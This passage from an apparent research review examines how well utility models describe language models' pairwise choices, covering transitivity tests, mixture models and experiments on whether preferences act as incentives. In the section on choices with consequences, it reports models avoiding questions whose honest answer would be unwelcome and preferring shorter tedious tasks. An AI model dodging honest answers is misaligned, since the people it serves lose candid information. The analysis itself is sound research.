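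To check calibration, we can group held-out pairs by their predicted probability. Among pairs with a prediction near 70%, the favoured option should win about 70% of the samples. The average is not enough, because it would also be 70% if the option won 95% of the time in half the pairs and 45% in the other half. We can therefore also check how much the win rate varies across pairs. With 20 answers per pair, sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, while the 95/45 split would give at least 25.

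We can summarise the mismatch on the pairs used in the fit by squaring each residual, dividing by its sampling variance and adding up the results. If Bradley-Terry is true, the total should be close to the number of pairs minus the number of adjustable scores. Suppose that with 20 answers per pair, a beats b 10 times, a beats c 11 times and b beats c 19 times, which is as close to the true probabilities as whole answers allow. Fitting Bradley-Terry to these tallies gives a total of about 6.5. If the model were true, the total would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so even 20 answers per pair can reveal a bad fit.

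The best way to learn whether assuming a ranking helps the predictions is to compare the fit with that of a model that doesn't assume one. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) describes such a model, which allows cycles. It replaces the score gap s(x) − s(y) in the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate number m(x,y) for each pair, where m(y,x) = −m(x,y). Bradley-Terry is the special case in which m(x,y) = s(x) − s(y) for every pair.

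With no further limit, this model would match every sampled pair and predict nothing about the others. Lee and Chen therefore cap the table's *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values, which favours tables built from a few strong patterns. In a game, a pattern might be a style of play that does well against some opponents and badly against others. Any local maximum of the likelihood is still a global maximum, so the software can find the best fit reliably.

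Their guarantee applies when the chance of observing each pair is at least of the order of ln(m)/m for m options. With 500 outcomes that is about 1.2%, and Mazeika and colleagues sampled 7% of pairs. But the main theorem also assumes that all pairs have roughly similar chances of being observed, so anyone planning this comparison should choose pairs at random instead of favouring near ties.

Lee and Chen tested the model on professional matches in the video game StarCraft II, where players choose among units with different strengths, and found that it predicted better than Bradley-Terry. It also performed well on professional tennis, where transitivity largely holds. In the best model for StarCraft II, more than 70% of triads violated strong stochastic transitivity, which three probabilities drawn at random would violate 75% of the time. The example with a, b and c would also count as a violation.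 The share of majority cycles must be much lower, because they can't make up much more than a quarter of the triads in a long list.

For a language model, the useful comparison has three fits to the same training pairs, scored by the probability they give to the answers on held-out pairs:

| Result on held-out pairs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry does as well as the others | one score per option is enough for these pairs |
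| Thurstone with separate variances beats Bradley-Terry, and Lee and Chen's model adds nothing | the options differ in how noisy they are |
| Lee and Chen's model beats both | the choices have structure that one mean and one variance per option miss |

The last result doesn't prove that majority cycles exist. For example, the four cars that buyers compared on both fuel economy and comfort had a clear ranking, although no single score could explain the choices. The next step is to find the triads where Lee and Chen's model predicts a cycle and draw fresh samples for their pairs. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of Bradley-Terry models, which are another alternative that allows cycles.

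A model that allows cycles can still produce a ranking. Lee and Chen point out that their model's choice probabilities need not define a global ranking, but they show how to order a group by each member's average strength against the others. When the group includes all the options, this average is again the Borda score.

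## Judging whether fitted utilities describe the system

A utility model can predict a language model's choices well without describing the process that produces them. It can also fit badly even when the majority choices form a ranking. Pairwise answers from fresh contexts often can't show whether the fitted utilities describe the underlying process, however many answers a researcher collects. Choices among three or more options, several answers given in one context, and behaviour outside the questionnaire can provide some of the missing evidence.

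### Four readings of a fit

The most familiar explanation is that the language model has a single ranking of the options and random errors make its answers vary. The strongest version allows the amount of noise to differ between options and even between pairs. A model might then compare two sums of money almost without error, but choose almost at random between money and a change in the law. Accurate predictions of held-out choices and low rates of cycles both support the single-ranking explanation.

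Chawla and colleagues favour the explanation that a model's answers come from several rankings, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". Companies train language models on text by millions of people with incompatible values, then adjust them using the judgments of many annotators. Each answer might therefore follow one of several consistent rankings, just as the adviser chose a meeting place according to that day's ranking.

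On a third reading, no stable ordering exists. The model computes each answer from the whole prompt, so a fitted utility summarises only its behaviour under those prompts. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offers evidence for this reading. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium option when the prompt associated the purchase with pleasure instead of usefulness. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. On this reading, utility models still fit well because long lists contain many pairs, such as saving 1,000 people or saving one, for which almost any prompt would produce the same choice.

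Finally, the ordering may be stable but affect only the model's answers to the questionnaire. Training text contains a lot of information about how people rank outcomes, and a model could reproduce such a ranking whenever someone asks for it.

| Reading | Pairs in fresh contexts | Several answers in one context | New wordings, menus and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy ordering | majorities form a ranking | errors are unrelated | same ranking |
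| Several orderings | triangle condition holds, cycles possible | answers tend to fit one ranking at a time | same set of rankings |
| No stable ordering | anything, including a good fit | cycles can recur | ranking changes |
| Questionnaire only | a good fit | consistent answers | no effect on other behaviour |

The last reading is compatible with either of the first two, since a questionnaire could draw on one ranking or on several.

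### A test of the strong condition on seven models

Chawla and colleagues tested seven models with public weights on four tasks of 50 items each. Two tasks had correct answers. They asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and whom a runaway car should hit. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task.

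They first put the items in order of Borda score. For any three items x, y and z in that order, they calculated how far the choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity,

max( max(p(x,y), p(y,z)) − p(x,z), 0 ),

and averaged this shortfall over all the triads. Sampling noise makes the average positive even when the strong condition holds. To find out how much noise could contribute, they fitted a curve that turns the gap between two items' Borda scores into a choice probability. The curve could take any shape, provided that it never fell and gave one half for a gap of zero. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve, with as many answers per pair as in the real data.

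The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. It stayed larger in separate tests of each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. Mixing prompts or averaging over orders therefore can't fully explain the difference, though position bias could still contribute.

The size of the effect varied widely. The median excess over the simulations was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway-car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this many answers, even a negligible violation is statistically significant. An excess as small as Qwen's could also come from the method, which uses Borda scores to approximate the underlying scores. The approximation is imperfect and works best when the underlying scores are close together.

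### What the violations rule out

The violations Chawla and colleagues found are evidence against the assumption that all options are equally noisy, but not against a single ordering in which some options are noisier than others.

DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about Denver, the 19th-largest US city, show why this matters. In the fitted mixture, Denver ranks third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the largest component. If we assume for simplicity that Denver is third in 41% of answers and 41st in the rest, it beats every city between those places 41% of the time.

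Suppose instead that there is one ordering, in which the cities in between have scores from −1 to 1 with very little noise, while Denver's score has a mean of −2.3 and a standard deviation of 10. Denver beats those cities between 37% and 45% of the time, which is nearly the same pattern. In both cases, a large city that almost always beats a smaller one beats Denver only about 60% of the time, so the strong condition fails by about 40 percentage points. This failure could come from several rankings of American cities or from one ranking in which Denver's place is very uncertain.

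Chawla and colleagues compared their mixture only with single-ordering models that satisfy the strong condition, so their results aren't evidence for several orderings over unequal noise. They acknowledge that their method can't separate several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

The violations are also compatible with a perfect majority ranking. The paper's appendix mentions results for the weak condition, but the table gives only the strong condition and a measure labelled "MST". This usually stands for moderate stochastic transitivity, but the caption defines it as a "multiplicative cycle residual", which appears to be the difference between the chances of a one-sample cycle in each direction. Bradley-Terry requires that difference to be zero, so a positive value is evidence against Bradley-Terry but not against the moderate condition.

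The sample majorities form a cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. But Chawla and colleagues picked this cycle as an illustration from 19,600 triads, so it doesn't show how common such cycles are. Their win counts would be enough to calculate the rate.

### What the mixture model adds

The mixture model has up to five components, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. Component k has weight π(k), gives option x the score s(k,x), and answers by a coin flip with probability α(k). The choice probability is

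p(x,y) = Σ π(k) · [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(s(k,y) − s(k,x))) ].

The coin flip represents cases in which a model declines to decide and says that it is picking at random.

Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an *effective number of components*, exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)). Three equal weights give exactly 3. The weights of 59%, 26% and 15% that they found in people's answers to the runaway-car dilemmas give about 2.6. The models' results were as follows, with an asterisk where the fit converged poorly:

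| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The best evidence for the extra components comes from held-out pairs, because a mixture that had only memorised its training pairs would not predict other pairs better. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups, left out one group at a time, and measured the squared error of the predicted choice probabilities for that group. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as Bradley-Terry, with or without coin flips. The gains were largest on the runaway-car and half-life tasks.

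But a mix of orderings doesn't explain all the violations. Eight of the 28 combinations in the table have an effective count of 1.00, and all eight violated the strong condition under every prompt and order. One is Gemma 4 31B on the runaway-car dilemmas, with a median excess shortfall of 3.3 percentage points. A single Bradley-Terry component always satisfies the strong condition, with or without coin flips, so the fitted model can't explain these violations. They might come from unequal noise, effects specific to a pair, or orderings too minor for the fit to detect.

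In other cases, the fit found several components that improved prediction little or not at all. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small or absent gains on jokes and city populations to the fits having little more than one component. But by their own counts, five of the seven models have at least 1.6 effective components on jokes and four have at least 2.2 on populations, which contradicts this explanation.

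The components may also reflect the prompts, because Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to the pooled answers. If a model ranks jokes one way when the prompt calls it a professional comedian and another way when it doesn't, the pooled answers come from two orderings, but the researcher's choice of prompt determines which one the model uses. Fitting the mixture separately to each prompt's answers would resolve this, whereas repeating the transitivity test within each prompt leaves the component counts unchecked.

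The high counts are also less certain than the low ones. Two of them are 4.9, close to the model's maximum of five. In simulations with known components, the method recovered one to three components well but was less accurate with five, especially for components with little weight.

A deeper problem is that the likelihood depends only on how many times each option beat each other option, and different mixtures of orderings can produce the same counts. Suppose half of a model's answers about whom to save rank a child first, a doctor second and an executive third, and the other half reverse that order. Every pair splits 50–50. The pairs still split 50–50 if the child and the doctor swap places in both orderings, which puts the child always in the middle instead of the doctor. When two mixtures match the data equally well, the assumed shape of the components and the prior determine which one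 the fit favours.

Labels such as "protects the vulnerable" therefore need support from outside the fit, and Chawla and colleagues list the lack of independent validation as a limitation. Some components are easy to interpret, such as the single ordering of Gemma 4 31B, which resembles the largest human component with a rank correlation of 0.68. Others are harder, such as a component of Gemma 3 12B that favours sparing pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller. The tasks with correct answers also yield several components, which Chawla and colleagues interpret as persistent confusion about particular items, so an extra component does not necessarily represent an extra set of values.

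The exact tests by Wasson and colleagues are evidence against a mixture of several orderings. Of their 60 sets of moral choices, 36 had a majority ranking but only 13 fitted a mixture, so at least 23 had a majority ranking without fitting a mixture. This can happen when choices from a single ordering are much noisier on some pairs than on others. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Wasson and colleagues tested each prompt separately with reasoning off, while Chawla and colleagues pooled prompts and let some models reason first. Pooling and reasoning could each make a mixture more likely to fit.

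### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities matter outside the questionnaire. Using the method of Mazeika and colleagues, they fitted utilities for seven models on each of four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving animals of various species, saving people in various countries, and enacting political policies. The 28 fits predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, and none fell below 88.9%.

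Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes. If preferred outcomes acted as incentives, the texts written for them should have won more often.

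They did not. Zhou and Ackerman also ran three other comparisons to check that the models could vary their quality and that the judges could notice:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
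| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models wrote no better essays when the offer was to save 1,000 people than when they were offered nothing, whether or not they could reason before writing.

This makes a large effect unlikely in these tasks. The effort instruction improved the texts, so the models had room to improve and the judges could recognise better work. The interval for preferred outcomes also excludes an effect as large as that of calling the model world-class, but not a small effect. The judges tied on 54% of the 8,400 comparisons, so the text with the preferred outcome won about 24% of all comparisons and the other text about 22%.

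The null result is weaker evidence about unusual preferences, such as favouring one nationality over another. Within each religion, species or country, the fitted utilities followed the number saved almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998, so many comparisons between the top and bottom thirds were mainly between saving many and saving few. The policies did not involve a number saved, and they also showed no reliable effect of utility on quality.

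Zhou and Ackerman also found that larger utility gaps didn't produce larger differences in quality. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they elicited the choices at temperature zero, where the model gives one fixed answer for each ordering of a pair. Those answers show which option the model picks but very little about how often it would pick that option in repeated sampling, so the spacing of the fitted utilities may be a poor measure of how strongly the model favours an outcome.

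The effort instruction is a limited comparison because companies train models to follow instructions. It shows that the models could write better texts, but not that any outcome could motivate them to do so. The harmful outcomes come closer to showing this, since the outcome itself changed the quality. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to oppose, but didn't include them in the fitted rankings. Adding them would show whether low utilities predict the drop in quality. If they do, the bottom of the ranking predicts some behavior outside the questionnaire, even if the top does not.

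Even if incentives had no effect, the ranking might still guide other choices. A conscientious translator may care who benefits from a translation and still do equally good work for everyone. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

### Choices with consequences

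In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they had picked. Among tasks of the same length, the models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had fewer preference cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues also found for choices between hypothetical outcomes.

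Choices can therefore be orderly even when they have consequences. But each model still chose by naming one of two options, much as in a questionnaire. The experiment also didn't test whether a ranking of hypothetical outcomes predicts which tasks a model will choose.

Preferences estimated from a model's answers seem to predict its later behaviour better when the questions closely resemble that behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred utilities from choices between actions with uncertain results. These utilities described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to standard preference questions with moves in strategic games. The answers implied a strong concern for the environment in every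 model, while the moves implied much less. Both, however, implied almost no concern about unequal payoffs.

### Larger menus

A utility fitted to pairs should also predict choices from three or more options, but portfolio experiments by Buchanan and Foster in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* suggest that it may not. Adding an inferior third portfolio changed the odds between the other two, by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 31B. The models' pairwise choices were nevertheless mostly transitive, and even the least consistent model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, chose transitively in 85.7% of tests. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' orderings are relatively stable but the strengths of their preferences are not. Utilities fitted to pairs may therefore rank the options in a larger menu correctly but mispredict how often each is chosen.

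Adding an option violates Luce's rule if it changes the odds between two others, but some mixtures of orderings allow such changes. Mixtures must satisfy a weaker condition called *regularity*, meaning that adding an option can't increase the probability of choosing any of the original ones. This is because, in each ordering, an original option that ranks first on the longer list must also rank first on the shorter one.

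Suppose a model chooses equally often between portfolios a and b, and adding an inferior portfolio c changes the odds to 15 to 1 in favour of a over b. Any mixture of orderings satisfies regularity, meaning that adding an option cannot increase another option's share of the choices. Portfolio a can therefore have at most 50%, which means b has at most about 3% and c at least about 47%. Unless the model picks c almost half the time, neither a mixture of orderings nor a model with one noisy utility per option can explain the change. Buchanan and Foster report odds averaged over positions, so checking regularity would require the three-way probabilities.

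Larger menus can also distinguish mixtures that agree on every pair. In the earlier example, suppose the prompt offers the child, the doctor and the executive together and asks whom to save first. Under the first mixture, the model picks the child half the time and never the doctor, while under the second it picks the doctor half the time and never the child.

### Several answers in one context

When the model gives each answer in a fresh context, the answers don't show which of them come from the same ranking. One way to find out is to ask many times for a complete ranking in a single reply. The share of rankings that place x above y then gives a prediction of p(x,y), which can be tested against the model's pairwise choices. The consistency of each list is not evidence that those choices are consistent, because a list is always a ranking even if the pairwise choices form cycles.

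Another way is to adapt Birnbaum's model of true preferences and random errors, known as a *true-and-error* model. Each context can serve as one of his rounds, in which the researcher asks about x and y, y and z, and z and x twice each. Suppose each step of the majority cycle, x over y, y over z and z over x, wins 63% of the time. The following three explanations all produce that figure:

| Explanation | Same answer to a repeated question | First three answers form a cycle | Same cycle both times |
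|---|---|---|---|
| Three rankings in equal shares, 10% errors | 82% | 9% | 0.7% |
| One cyclic preference, 37% errors | 54% | 30% | 7% |
| A cycle in two thirds of contexts and its reverse in the rest, 10% errors | 82% | 73% | 53% |

A few hundred shared contexts would easily distinguish these explanations if the answers were otherwise independent.

Answers collected in one conversation may not be independent, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input. A model that repeats its earlier answers to stay consistent will look as if it has a fixed preference. Changing the order of the questions and rewording the repeats would help to detect this. It may be better to have the model write a statement of its priorities, then copy that statement into separate contexts and ask one question in each. The answers then share the statement but can't influence one another. If different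 statements lead to different rankings, the researcher has found several orderings and can compare the statements to see what distinguishes them.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, point out that transitive preferences can produce a majority cycle if the noise is asymmetric. To distinguish these cycles from nontransitive preferences, they also used response times, because people decide faster when a choice is easy. Preferences were nontransitive in 19% of option sets in one data set and 14% in another, counting only sets where the method could identify every preference around a possible cycle. The length of a language model's reasoning might serve the same purpose, but only if longer reasoning reliably indicates a closer choice.

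### Evidence that would separate the readings

1. **Compare rival models on the same held-out pairs.** Include Thurstone's model with separate variances, a mixture of orderings, and a model that allows any pattern of cycles. If Thurstone's model predicts as well as the mixture, the pairs give no reason to assume several orderings.
2. **Analyse each prompt separately.** If each prompt yields one ordering and only the pooled answers yield several, the orderings depend on the prompts. If small changes in wording reverse the ranking, there is no stable ordering across those wordings.
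3. **Check majorities and the triangle condition with new samples.** A clear majority cycle is evidence against one ordering with symmetric noise. A clear failure of the triangle condition rules out a pure mixture of orderings, though not one ordering with different error rates on different pairs.
4. **Offer three or more options at once.** If adding an option makes an existing one more popular, neither a mixture of orderings nor one noisy utility per option can explain the choices across both menus.
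5. **Collect full rankings in one context.** If they fall into distinct groups and their shares predict the pairwise choices, this supports several orderings. If they cluster around one ranking, it supports one noisy ordering.
6. **Repeat questions within a context.** Frequent agreement on the same cycle is evidence against any set of rankings, provided that the model is not just copying its earlier answers.
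7. **Change the form of the question.** *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a model's judgments fit a single utility in dollars, where the value of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. Failing this test is evidence against such a utility. Passing it doesn't show that the utility matches the person whose preferences the model is supposed to represent.
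8. **Predict other behaviour in advance.** Fit the utilities first, then use them to predict which actions the model takes when its choice determines what happens next. Include harmful outcomes, and compare pairs that differ in what the model saves but not in how many. If the utilities predict answers to new questions but none of these actions, the questionnaire-only reading gains support.
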